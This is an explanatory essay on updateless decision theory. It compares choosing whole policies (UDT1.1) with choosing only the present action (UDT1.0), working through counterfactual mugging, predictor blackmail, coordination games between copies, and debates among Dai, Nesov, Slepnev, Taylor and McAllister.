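# Does updateless decision theory need a whole policy, or only the behaviour that actually occurs?

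## Policies, branches and what "off the path" can mean

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose behaviour others may be able to predict. An agent that follows it works out which plan would have looked best before it saw anything, then carries out the part of that plan that covers its present situation, rather than choosing the action that looks best given everything it has seen. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong.

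Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call it "ex ante policy optimisation", where "ex ante" means before the event.

A plan made in advance might cover only what the agent will actually do, or also what it would have done had a coin landed the other way, or even what it would do in situations that the plan itself guarantees will never arise. People who agree that an agent should act on its advance plan still disagree about how much of the plan it has to work out. Some of that disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between different reasons why a situation might not arise.

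### The formal setting

Decision theorists score outcomes with a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent likes the outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is if the agent makes that choice. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, before any observation. When an ordinary Bayesian agent observes something, it updates by dropping every possibility that the observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one again.

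Now let the agent act over n steps. At each step it receives an observation from a finite set O and then takes an action from a finite set A. A history, h, is the sequence of observations and actions up to some point. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action π(h) to every history at which the agent may have to act. The environment, e, takes the policy and the history so far and returns a probability distribution over the next observation:

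e(π, h) = a probability distribution over O

Running π against e for n steps gives a probability distribution over complete histories, written π⋈e. With a utility U for each complete history, the basic updateless rule is:

π* = the policy π with the highest expected value of U under π⋈e

The agent then does π*(h) when it finds itself at h. The environment e includes the probabilities of coin flips and dice rolls. If the agent is unsure which of several environments it faces, it averages over them with its prior weights, and it keeps those weights whatever it later observes. It uses its observations to find its place in the policy, but not to remove the other branches of the tree from the calculation.

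Unusually, e in this setting can depend on π as well as on the history h. In a game of dice, the next observation depends only on the history, so e(h) would be enough. A policy-dependent environment may respond differently depending on what the agent would do elsewhere, usually because it contains a predictor. A predictor is someone or something that has read the agent's source code, or knows the agent well, and acts on a forecast of its behaviour. The thought experiments mostly use a predictor named Omega, who is honest and almost never wrong.

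Without a predictor, being updateless makes no practical difference. Suppose the first observation is o with probability P(o), and write π_o for the part of the policy that covers everything after o. Then

expected utility of π = the sum, over all o, of P(o) × V_o(π_o)

where V_o is the expected utility from o onwards. Each term contains its own piece of the policy and no other piece. So the agent maximises the sum by maximising each V_o separately, which is exactly what it would do if it waited to see o and then updated. A predictor spoils this, because V_o may now depend on what the agent would do after some other observation, and the sum no longer comes apart into separate problems.

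Soares and Fallenstein also argue informally that choosing by policy and conditioning on observations often lead to the same action. Where they differ, they argue, the agent that chooses by policy does better, since it can always imitate an agent that conditions, but not vice versa. "Better" here has to mean better on average according to the prior. Someone who thinks an agent should judge by its current beliefs won't accept that measure, and the standard example shows why.

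### Counterfactual mugging

The example is adapted from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with smaller sums. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. On heads, Omega gives the agent $100 if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent learns this at the same time as the rules.

The agent has only one decision to make, so it has two policies to compare:

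Pay on tails: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45

Refuse on tails: 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0

Paying is worth $45 in advance, and the updateless agent pays. (Nesov's own figures are $100 and $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950.)

An agent that conditions on tails instead gives heads probability 0 and tails probability 1. Paying is then worth 0 × 100 − 1 × 10 = −10 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry, agents refuse under both causal decision theory, which values an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which values an action by what it is evidence for. Both kinds of agent condition on tails, which removes the $100 from their calculation.

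The agent that refuses to pay has calculated correctly. Before the toss, it would have agreed that paying was the better policy, and it would have signed a contract binding itself to pay if someone had offered one. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. The agent is left with two conflicting evaluations of paying, +45 before the toss and −10 after it, and an updateless agent goes by the earlier one. Anyone who finds the −10 decisive has a reason to reject UDT altogether, regardless of how much of a policy it needs.

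An updating agent may still pay if it thinks it could be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second one behind. If the predictor made its forecast by simulating the agent, the agent should give some probability to being the simulation, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. Cooper and colleagues study how far such beliefs can bring causal decision theory into line with the best advance policy. If the same idea is applied to the mugging, an agent that gives even odds to being Omega's simulation, and cares about the real agent's money, recovers the $45 by causal reasoning, since paying earns $100 if it is the simulation and costs $10 if it is not.

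Dai (2009) showed the link between the two branches by writing the mugging as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with the sides of the coin swapped. In the branch where Omega asks for money, the program calls the agent's decision procedure. In the other branch, it calls Omega's prediction routine, which takes that same procedure as an input. An agent choosing an output therefore has to consider what both calls will return.

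This works even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely, and with stakes of $10 and $100 the required increase is small. If paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by d, its expected gain is 0.5 × 100 × d and its expected cost is 0.5 × 10, so it is worthwhile whenever d is above 0.1. A predictor who is right 56% of the time about both payers and refusers would be accurate enough.

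Although Dai's procedure never sets a probability to zero and rescales the others, it can safely ignore any possible world that never calls it with the present input and whose course is logically independent of its output. So even in the founding version of UDT, an agent has to consider only what its present output can affect. Where there are predictors, this can include branches that the agent knows did not happen.

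The weight of those branches depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and No-mega's reward is $100. In advance, a policy of paying Omega is worth 45 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%, a threshold that another commenter derived with different sums in the same proportions. An agent that meets Omega knows it did not meet No-mega, but if it is updateless, it still gives No-mega its prior weight.

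### Three reasons a branch may not happen

Game theorists call a history "on-path" if it has positive probability under the players' strategies and "off-path" if it has zero probability. People also use "off the path" more loosely for anything that did not occur, which covers at least three different things.

An unrealised branch is one that could have happened but by chance didn't. Suppose the coin in the mugging lands heads. Omega then hands over $100 or keeps it, depending on what the agent would have done on tails. Tails had probability 1/2 whatever the agent's policy was, so behaviour on tails affects the expected utility even if no one is predicting anything. An agent that would have done something ruinous on tails had a bad policy, even though the coin landed heads.

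Other branches are self-closed, meaning that the agent closes them by its own earlier action. Suppose an agent can leave a casino, or stay and bet on red or black. It leaves, which closes the branch where it bets. "Leave, but bet on red if I stay" and "leave, but bet on black if I stay" are different rules, but they produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. As long as nobody responds to the difference, neither rule is better.

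A predictor can also prevent a branch from occurring by responding to the policy. In Soares and Fallenstein's example of counterfactual blackmail, a researcher has the source code of an agent that trades on the stock market, and can predict that agent perfectly. The researcher has built a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

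An agent that conditions on the virus being out compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus against it. Refusing to pay while the virus is live therefore has probability zero under this agent's policy, yet including that response in the policy saves $100 million. Transparent Newcomb, in which a predictor fills a visible box only for agents who would then leave a second box untouched, can have the same structure.

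The casino tables and the live virus both have probability zero, so both are off-path in the game theorist's sense. The agent rules out the tables by leaving the casino, but an agent that would refuse the blackmailer need not do anything to rule out the virus. The researcher rules it out in response to the agent's policy, and that response depends on a refusal that never occurs. We can call the virus branch predictor-closed.

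Whether a branch is reachable depends on the policy as well as on the history. For an agent that pays, the live virus is the realised history. A predictor may also shift the probability of a branch a long way without closing it, as in a companion case that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail. Here the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is coming, writes to ask for $100 million in exactly two circumstances: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

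Pay on receiving the letter: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Refuse on receiving the letter: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Payers get the letter 99.6% of the time and refusers get it 0.4% of the time. Refusers therefore sometimes have to refuse, and their refusal can be observed. In the virus case, nobody ever sees a refusal. If the researcher mistakenly released the virus against a refuser one time in a thousand, refusing would cost $150,000 on average and would still be far better than paying. The branch where the refusal happens would then be unlikely but reachable. Much of the dispute over unreachable behaviour is about whether one may always assume a small chance of error like this.

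### What authors mean by a full policy

Writers differ on which branches a "full" policy includes. Soares and Fallenstein mean a map from observations to actions. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011), a short formal restatement of Dai's proposals, uses a function from every input the algorithm might receive to an output. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article, a player's pure strategy specifies her choice at every turn she has. Game theorists normally take this to include turns that her own earlier moves would prevent. On that convention, the agent at the casino has four strategies (two first moves times two bets), and two of them differ only in what the agent would do at tables where it will never sit.

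The convention doesn't fit the usual description of a strategy as a plan of action, since a plan to leave doesn't need to include what to bet. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" doesn't match how game theorists use the term. In his view, an equilibrium strategy (a best reply to the other players' strategies) describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, the entry for the casino tables is part of the case for leaving, because the agent would have bet on red and probably lost if it had stayed. The entry need not describe anything the agent intends to do.

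Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, defines a policy more narrowly. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of environments, and the agent judges a policy by its worst case in the set. A policy is a tree that gives a first action, then an action for each observation that might follow it, and so on. It has no entry for any history in which the agent's past actions contradict the policy. A full policy gives an action for every other history. The casino therefore allows three full policies instead of four: leave, stay and bet on red, or stay and bet on black.

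So the infra-Bayesian definition already leaves out self-closed branches. It keeps unrealised branches and predictor-closed ones, because the tree has an entry for every observation that might follow the agent's actions, including those a predictor will never let it have. Leaving out self-closed branches does limit the framework, though probably only slightly. An environment cannot depend on what the agent would have bet had it stayed, because the policy doesn't specify that, so the framework as it stands cannot model a predictor who rewards people for what they would have bet.

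So two authors can seem to disagree about whether UDT needs a full policy when they only use "off the path" differently. Someone who thinks an agent needn't decide what to bet after it has left the casino can still think it must decide what to do about the virus.

### Three answers

The most demanding answer is that the agent must choose a whole policy. In UDT1.1, it uses the prior to score every complete policy, picks the best, and takes the action that policy assigns to its present situation. A more modest answer is that the agent need only choose its present action. In UDT1.0, Dai's original version, it scores each available action by prior expected utility and relies on its beliefs about what it would do elsewhere. This agent is also updateless, since it never discards the branches that its observation rules out. In McAllister's notation, the agent's routine for estimating consequences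 takes a single input and a single output as its argument in UDT1.0, and an entire input-output map in UDT1.1.

The remaining answer is that only reachable behaviour matters. On this view, if a history has probability zero under the policy, the policy's entry for that history cannot by itself secure a better outcome. People who hold this view need to explain the case of the blackmailer with the virus. They can say, for instance, that no predictor is perfect, so the branch has some positive probability.

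Counterfactual mugging cannot distinguish between these three answers, because an agent pays under all of them. The agent acts at only one point, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so both are reachable. Distinguishing the choice of a whole policy from the choice of a present action requires a problem with at least two decision points, where the best action at one depends on the action at the other. Testing the restriction to reachable behaviour requires a case like the virus, in which the payoff seems to depend on a branch with probability zero.

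## The case for choosing the whole policy

When Wei Dai worked through examples of updateless decision theory, he often described the agent as finding the best policy, meaning the function that would do best over all its possible inputs, and then applying it to its actual input. His written definition, now called UDT1.0, compared only the possible outputs for the input received. Dai at first thought the two procedures would give the same result, because the agent would take account of the logical correlations between instances of itself. In 2010 he found an apparent counterexample and revised the theory.

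The assumption was natural because it holds in the best-known problem about copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of which cares only about its own payoff. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays a dollar more whatever the other agent does. But the two agents run the same algorithm on the same problem, so their outputs must match, and each need only compare $2 with $1. An updateless agent cooperates, and choosing that single action is enough because the choice settles what both agents do.

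### Two copies that must differ

In Dai's counterexample, two copies of an agent cannot communicate with each other. One sees "1" and the other sees "2". Each must output A or B, and each gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they are the same. The copies have the same preferences and don't care which of them gets the money, so both want the total to be $20 rather than $0.

Suppose the copy that sees "1" reasons as it would in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It concludes that the other copy will output the same letter it does, so they get nothing whether it chooses A or B. This reasoning gives no guidance, and it is also invalid here. A program can return different outputs for different inputs, so what the agent does on seeing "1" doesn't determine what it does on seeing "2".

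Instead of assuming that its copy will match it, the agent could give even odds to the copy outputting A or B. Each of its own outputs is then worth $10 on average. Or it could assume, optimistically, that its copy will always do the opposite, making each output worth $20. Both outputs score the same under all of these assumptions, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties. If it picks alphabetically, it outputs A. The copy that sees "2" reasons the same way and also outputs A, so they get nothing. If each copy tosses a coin, they succeed only half the time.

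Now let each copy choose a complete map from inputs to outputs. There are only four:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the four maps are tied for best. But each copy can compare the maps before it considers which number it saw, so both copies do the same calculation. If they break the tie alphabetically, both choose "A on 1, B on 2". Each then looks up its own number, and they output different letters. The inference "my copy does what I do" is valid again, because the copies now share the choice of a map, and a single map can assign them different letters.

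The tie-breaking rule must be fixed. If each copy picked at random between the two best maps, half the time they would pick different maps and output the same letter.

### The procedure

McAllister states the revised theory, UDT1.1, with a set X of inputs that the algorithm might receive, a set Y of outputs, and a set I of maps from inputs to outputs that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be implementing. The world is a list of programs, and E stands for one way in which all of them might run. U(E) is the utility of their running that way. A function M, which Dai calls the "mathematical intuition", gives the probability M(f, E) that the programs would run as in E if the algorithm implemented the map f. The procedure is then:

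EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

f* = the map f in I with the highest EU(f)

On receiving input X, return f*(X)

The algorithm does not use its input until the last line. McAllister notes that as long as the algorithm stores f*, it never needs to calculate another expected utility.

In Dai's game, the world is a single program that runs the agent twice, and each map leads to exactly one course of events, so M is trivial for UDT1.1. For UDT1.0, M has to give the probability of each course of events if the agent returns A on "1". That depends on what the agent returns on "2", which isn't specified. M therefore has to supply the agent's expectations about its own behaviour on other inputs, and Dai's theory doesn't explain how to derive them. UDT1.1 doesn't need these expectations, because f already specifies the agent's behaviour on every input. McAllister has defended UDT1.0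 by arguing that it would also win the game with a suitable M.

The imitation argument that Soares and Fallenstein make against conditioning also implies that UDT1.1 does at least as well as UDT1.0, as judged by the prior. An agent that picks its actions one at a time still ends up implementing some map, and no map in I has higher expected utility under the prior than f*. This argument leaves out the computation needed for the search, which is considerable because the number of maps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It also assumes that payoffs depend only on which map the agent implements, not on how the agent chose it.

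### One agent as several players

The guarantee that UDT1.1 never does worse matters little if choosing one action at a time nearly always does as well. We can see why it might not by treating the agent at each observation as a separate player in a game. In Dai's game these players are actual copies, while in a problem like counterfactual mugging they are the same agent in different branches, only one of which happens.

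All these players have the same payoff if the agent is updateless, because each evaluates outcomes by the same prior and utility function. If the agent updates, their payoffs differ, because each cares only about the branch it is in. In the mugging, if they could vote on the agent's policy, the player on heads would vote for paying on tails, which earns the $100, and the player on tails would vote against it. Caspar Oesterheld draws a similar conclusion in a comment on Jessica Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. He writes that an agent may favour different policies given different observations, so it needs the perspective from before the observation to rank whole policies consistently.

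A shared payoff removes the conflict, but it doesn't guarantee coordination. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. When everyone has the same payoff, the best combination of strategies is always an equilibrium, since nobody could improve on it, but there can also be worse equilibria.

There are clearer illustrations of this than Dai's game. The game has two equilibria in which neither copy randomises, and both are optimal. If both copies output A, either could fix the problem by switching. The copies fail because they can't tell which of the two equilibria to aim for.

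Changing the payoffs gives an example with a bad equilibrium. The copies still see "1" and "2", but now each gets $100 if both output A, $200 if both output B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose an agent expects to output A on both inputs. Whichever one it sees, it compares $100 for A with nothing for B, and outputs A. Its expectations about itself are correct, and each of its actions is the best response to the other, yet it gets $100 when it could have had $200. Outputting B would be worthwhile only if the agent thought its copy had more than a one-in-three chance of outputting B. "Always A" is a local optimum because changing the output for only one input makes things worse, but changing both improves the payoff.

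Predictors can easily create payoffs like these. If an agent has two available actions in each of four situations, a predictor that knows what the agent would do in all four can assign a separate payoff to each of the sixteen combinations. The agent may then be unable to reach the best combination by improving one action at a time.

Taylor's post gives a precise version of the argument. Her agent moves through a series of states. In each state it sees an observation and chooses an action by that observation alone, with no memory of earlier ones. Any predictor makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent, so the prediction is just another state in which the agent acts. For a policy π, let F(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Taylor calls π locally optimal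 if, at every observation o, each action that π might take has the highest possible value of:

the sum, over all states s in which the agent sees o, of F(s) × Q(s, a)

This is causal decision theory for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in. The agent considers a state more likely the more often it expects to be there, which is called the self-indication assumption (the "SIA" in Taylor's title).

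Taylor proves that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. If a policy sometimes takes action a at observation o, although another action, a′, has a higher score there, then shifting a little probability from a to a′ raises expected utility by roughly the amount shifted times the difference in scores. The original policy therefore wasn't globally optimal. Taylor explains that the converse is false because not every Nash equilibrium in a cooperative game is optimal. On her account, an updateless agent in these environments does what causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption recommends, but also has some way to ensure that the result is globally optimal. UDT1.1 does this by brute-force search over whole policies.

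Taylor's local test is more lenient than UDT1.0, so its failure to pick out the best policy doesn't immediately count against UDT1.0. Suppose we remove the "1" and "2" from the game with the $100 and $200 payoffs, so that both copies see the same input. "Always A" still passes Taylor's test, because Q changes what one copy does and leaves the other following π. But UDT1.0 evaluates returning B every time it receives this input, calculates that both copies would get $200, and outputs B.

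But Oesterheld, commenting on Taylor's post, worked out a test that also changes the action at every occurrence of an observation at once. Every optimal policy passes his test too, but he adds that suboptimal policies may also pass when there are several observations. If we put the "1" and "2" back, "always A" passes again. UDT1.0's remaining difficulty is therefore coordinating between different observations.

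Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, explained the asymmetry in terms of control. Before any observation, the agent controls all of its later selves, so it can coordinate them from a common source. It is much less clear how the self that saw one thing could control the self that saw another. Nesov also expected coordination problems to have a local solution, since one can pose them for two agents with nothing in common.

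### Choosing an equilibrium or making one attainable

Vladimir Slepnev, who has also worked on the theory, rejected the description of UDT1.1 as a way of selecting the right equilibrium when UDT1.0 can settle on the wrong one. In a discussion of UDT and Nash equilibria, he offered two games to show why. In both, Alice and Bob run the same decision procedure in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

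In the matching game, both players win $100 if they both press button 1 and $200 if they both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.

In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press, and the instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. If neither obeys, they get nothing.

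Slepnev claimed that the matching game has several equilibria but UDT1.0 can solve it, while the obedience game has only one and UDT1.0 cannot. He concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria attainable and has nothing to do with selecting among them.

His claims about the number of equilibria are correct. The matching game has three equilibria. In two of them, both players always press the same button, since the best response to either button is to press it too. In the third, each player presses button 1 with probability 2/3, which makes both buttons worth about $67, so neither gains by changing. In the obedience game, obeying is better whatever the other player does. It brings $500 instead of $100 if the other obeys, and $100 instead of nothing if the other doesn't. So for any given pair of instructions, the only equilibrium is for both to obey.

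The same is true of complete policies, provided that each instruction has some chance of being given. Suppose the experimenter chooses each instruction by an independent toss of a fair coin. Always obeying is worth $500 to each player. Always pressing the same button obeys half the instructions and is worth (500 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4 = $175. Always disobeying is worth nothing. The agent can improve any of the worse policies by changing its response to one instruction, so none of them is a local optimum.

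In saying that UDT1.0 fails at the obedience game, Slepnev has in mind a version of the theory that uses proofs instead of probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a procedure for whole policies. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it tries the policies in a fixed order. It returns the first policy for which it can prove that if the agent adopts it, the outcome follows. In Dai's game, it would start with the $20 outcome, find no proof for "always A", and then find one for "A on 1, B on 2". Both copies would run the same search and so choose the same policy.

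Slepnev's proof-based UDT1.0 instead tries to prove what follows if every instance that receives a particular input takes a particular action. In the matching game both players have the same input, so it can prove that pressing 1 leads to $100 and pressing 2 leads to $200, and it presses 2. In the obedience game, it can't prove that if everyone told to press button 1 does so, the payoff is $500, because the other player may have been told to press button 2, and the condition doesn't specify what that player does. UDT1.1 can prove that a policy of obeying every instruction leads to $500, since that policy covers both players.

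The other participant in the discussion replied that obeying is better anyway, unless the agent thinks that its obeying makes the other copy less likely to obey. But even then disobeying can't be the better choice, because obeying brings at least $100 whatever the other copy does, and disobeying never brings more than $100. At worst the two choices tie, if the agent is certain that the other copy will do the opposite of whatever it does. An agent that estimates probabilities therefore doesn't need UDT1.1 to solve the obedience game. Nor does a proof-based agent, if it can compare upper and lower limits on the payoff as well as exact values.

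Another of Slepnev's examples has the same weakness. He proposed a version of Dai's game in which both copies prefer one of the two successful outcomes, so there is no tie to break, and argued that UDT1.0 still couldn't solve it. Suppose "A on 1, B on 2" pays a total of $24 and the reverse pays $20. The copy that sees "1" can't prove that outputting A leads to any particular sum. But if it gives even odds to the other copy's outputs, A is worth $12 and B is worth $10, so it outputs A. By the same reasoning, the copy that sees "2" values B at $12 and A at $10, so it outputs B and they get the $24.

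The other participant suspected that UDT1.0 succeeds in the matching game only because Slepnev assumed that the two players' actions are correlated, and that a real guarantee would require UDT1.1. This is partly right. If both players have exactly the same input and the same deterministic program, the correlation follows from the description of the game. But if Alice's room has "Alice" on the door and Bob's has "Bob", the inputs differ, and we return to the case of two distinguishable copies with $100 and $200 payoffs. The proof-based UDT1.0 can then prove nothing useful about either button. A probabilistic UDT1.0 that expects the other player to press 1 also presses 1, and gets only $100.

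The two were describing what UDT1.1 adds to different versions of UDT1.0. If an agent has to prove exactly what its action leads to, choosing a policy lets it derive some solutions it otherwise couldn't, including the solution to a game with only one equilibrium. If the agent estimates probabilities instead, choosing a policy mainly helps it select among solutions, as with the labelled rooms. Slepnev accepted that this difference might blur once the theory relied on a "mathematical intuition" instead of proofs, and said the only way to find out was to formalise the intuition. The labelled rooms make a better case for UDT1.1 than his obedience game does, because both versions of UDT1.0 can go wrong in them.

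### When the players have different preferences

The players in all these games share the same goal, and Dai called his fix straightforward only where every agent has the same source code and preferences. He also described a harder game between two agents who are identical except for what they want. Each chooses C or D. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chose D gets 5 and the one who chose C gets 4. Each agent would rather be the one who chooses D, so there is no longer a single score for ranking the maps, and Dai could see no principled way for the agents to settle on one of the two good outcomes.

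*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats this as an open problem for updateless agents in general, and raises the question of how two of them could predict and trust each other. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn about each other by playing the game many times, in reality or in imagination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that kind of learning leads to mutual defection.

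Slepnev thought that one could at least extend UDT to players who are not copies but have the same utility function. If they all follow UDT, they are in a Nash equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility possible. A player could therefore follow UDT without first proving theorems about the other players' minds. Slepnev had long regarded the need for such proofs as the obstacle to using UDT in real life. Another commenter pointed out that this works only if the player is justified in assuming that the others follow UDT too, and Slepnev agreed that this was the better way to put it. If Bob is going to press button 1 for his own reasons, Alice does better to press 1 as well than to press 2 alone.

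A single agent choosing its own policy doesn't have this problem. Its other selves have the same preferences and make the same input-independent calculation, so when it picks f*, it can rely on them to carry out the rest of f*.

### Which problems are fair

UDT1.1's guarantee assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's map from inputs to outputs. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge gave $1,000 to any agent that picks the alphabetically first option as a matter of principle, and nothing to an agent that picks the same option after calculating its expected utility. UDT1.1 would do badly, but few people would blame the theory for that. Decision theorists call a problem "fair" if it rewards agents for how they behave and not for how they reason. So it matters which behaviour a fair problem may take into account.

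Arbital's online reference entry *Updateless decision theories* defines a fair problem differently for different theories. For an updateless theory, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any sense input, whether or not it receives that input. For the "updateful" form of timeless decision theory, an earlier theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually received. A timeless agent treats its decision as the output of an algorithm that may also be running elsewhere, but in this form it still updates on what it sees.

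Counterfactual mugging is fair by the wider standard but unfair by the narrower one. When the coin lands heads, an agent that would have refused to pay on tails gets nothing because of its response to an input it never received. By the narrower standard, this loss is no evidence against the agent's decision theory, whereas by the wider standard the agent has done worse than it could have.

Dai's game is harder to classify. Both numbers do appear, but each copy sees only one. If the inputs "actually received" are those of a single copy, the payoff depends on behaviour given an input that this copy didn't receive, so the game is unfair by the narrower standard. If they are the inputs of the algorithm, which runs twice, the game is fair by both standards.

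If we accept the wider standard, the case for choosing whole policies follows quite directly. A payoff that can depend on the agent's response to any input is a function of the complete map from inputs to responses. An agent that considers only one entry in the map has to fill in the others, and if it does so from its expectations about itself, it can get trapped into always choosing A. This argument will not convince someone who accepts only the narrower standard, because the two sides disagree about which problems a theory should handle well.

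Arbital defines updateless theories as those that maximise over policies, which fits UDT1.1 but not UDT1.0. Arbital's two standards therefore contrast updating with choosing a whole policy, and they leave out UDT1.0, which does neither. The wider standard doesn't by itself rule out UDT1.0, though, because UDT1.0 can take account of payoffs that depend on its responses to other inputs, as it does when it pays in the mugging.

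The wider standard also covers responses to inputs with probability zero, not just to coins that might have landed the other way. Arbital lists refusing bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game among the benefits of updateless theories. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A proposer who perfectly foresees that the responder would refuse a low offer has a reason not to make one, just as the blackmailer had a reason not to release the virus. The responder then gets a better share because of how it would have responded to a low offer, which is an input with probability zero. Arbital's phrase "any kind of sense input" sets no minimum probability, so this dependence is fair by Arbital's standard.

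## The case for choosing only the present action

An agent that uses UDT1.0 chooses only its response to what it is now observing. Its payoff may also depend on the rest of its policy, which it predicts rather than chooses. A defender of UDT1.0 can agree with a defender of UDT1.1 about which policy is best but deny that the agent has to search through policies to follow it.

To compare the two theories, we can split a policy into a, the response to the present observation, and r, the responses to everything else. Let V(a, r) be the prior expected utility of the two together. Then

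UDT1.0's score for a = the sum, over all r, of P(r | a) × V(a, r)

UDT1.1's score for a = the highest V(a, r) for any r

The first score is an average and the second is a maximum. P(r | a) is the agent's estimate of how it behaves elsewhere, given that it does a here.

Suppose the best policy is to do a* here and r* elsewhere, and the agent is certain that if it does a*, it also does r*. Then a* scores V(a*, r*), the highest value of any policy. Any other action scores an average of policy values, none of which is higher. So no other action can score higher than a*, whatever the agent believes it would do elsewhere if it took that action. If the agent also breaks ties in favour of the action it expects to take, it will carry out the best policy one action at a time without comparing policies.

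In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also give a practical reason for preferring UDT1.0. They think nobody could build a powerful agent that settles all its responses in one computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking in new situations. They cite Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which requires a theory of self-trust to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do. UDT1.0 fits this principle better because the agent considers one response at a time and may remain uncertain about the others.

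### McAllister's winning beliefs

McAllister's defence of UDT1.0 uses Dai's two-copy game, which pays a total of $20 if the outputs differ. We can call the four possible courses of events AA, AB, BA and BB, with the output on "1" written first. For M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", McAllister proposed a function that is certain in every case:

| Input | Predicted result of outputting A | Predicted result of outputting B |
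|---|---|---|
| "1" | AB, $20 | BB, $0 |
| "2" | AA, $0 | AB, $20 |

The copy that sees "1" expects $20 from outputting A and nothing from outputting B, so it outputs A. The copy that sees "2" expects nothing from A and $20 from B, so it outputs B. The result is AB, as both copies predicted, and they get the $20. McAllister added that the copies' predictions for the outputs they rejected also make sense. If someone interfered with the first copy and forced it to output B, the second copy would still output B, and the result would be BB.

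Nesov called this cheating because, in his view, McAllister had picked the winning strategy himself and then built it into M. Nesov argued that one could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1.0 agent makes the worst possible choice in any situation. McAllister answered that he was giving an existence proof. Dai's theory leaves M unspecified, so an agent with this M is a UDT1.0 agent, and it wins. He accepted that how a builder should find such an M was an open problem, but said one could solve it without moving to UDT1.1.

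McAllister's reply does establish that UDT1.0 is compatible with winning. Nesov wanted something else, a general method that would lead to a winning M without anyone first working out the answer. McAllister then tried to supply part of one, with three conditions on M that don't mention which strategy wins:

- M is certain about what follows from each output.
- M is accurate, so the agent gets the utility it expects.
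- M is counterfactually accurate: if someone forced a different output on one input and left the others alone, M's prediction for that output would come true.

He worked through the cases and found that only two functions meet all three conditions in Dai's game. One leads to AB and the other to BA. Both win, so a builder could choose between them alphabetically.

But an agent that meets these conditions is at a local optimum. It correctly predicts what it will get and what it would get if it changed its response to one input, and it keeps its response only if the change wouldn't help. In Dai's game, every local optimum happens to be a best policy, but in the $100 and $200 game with labelled inputs, an agent that is certain it always outputs A also meets all three conditions and gets half of what it could. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general.

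He also suspected that in some other game, counterfactual accuracy might exclude every winning agent. This can't happen in games like these, where the map from inputs to outputs determines the payoff. Consider an agent whose beliefs match the alphabetically first of the best maps. Changing the output at a single input either lowers the payoff or produces an equally good map that comes later in the alphabet, so the agent will follow the first map if it breaks ties alphabetically.

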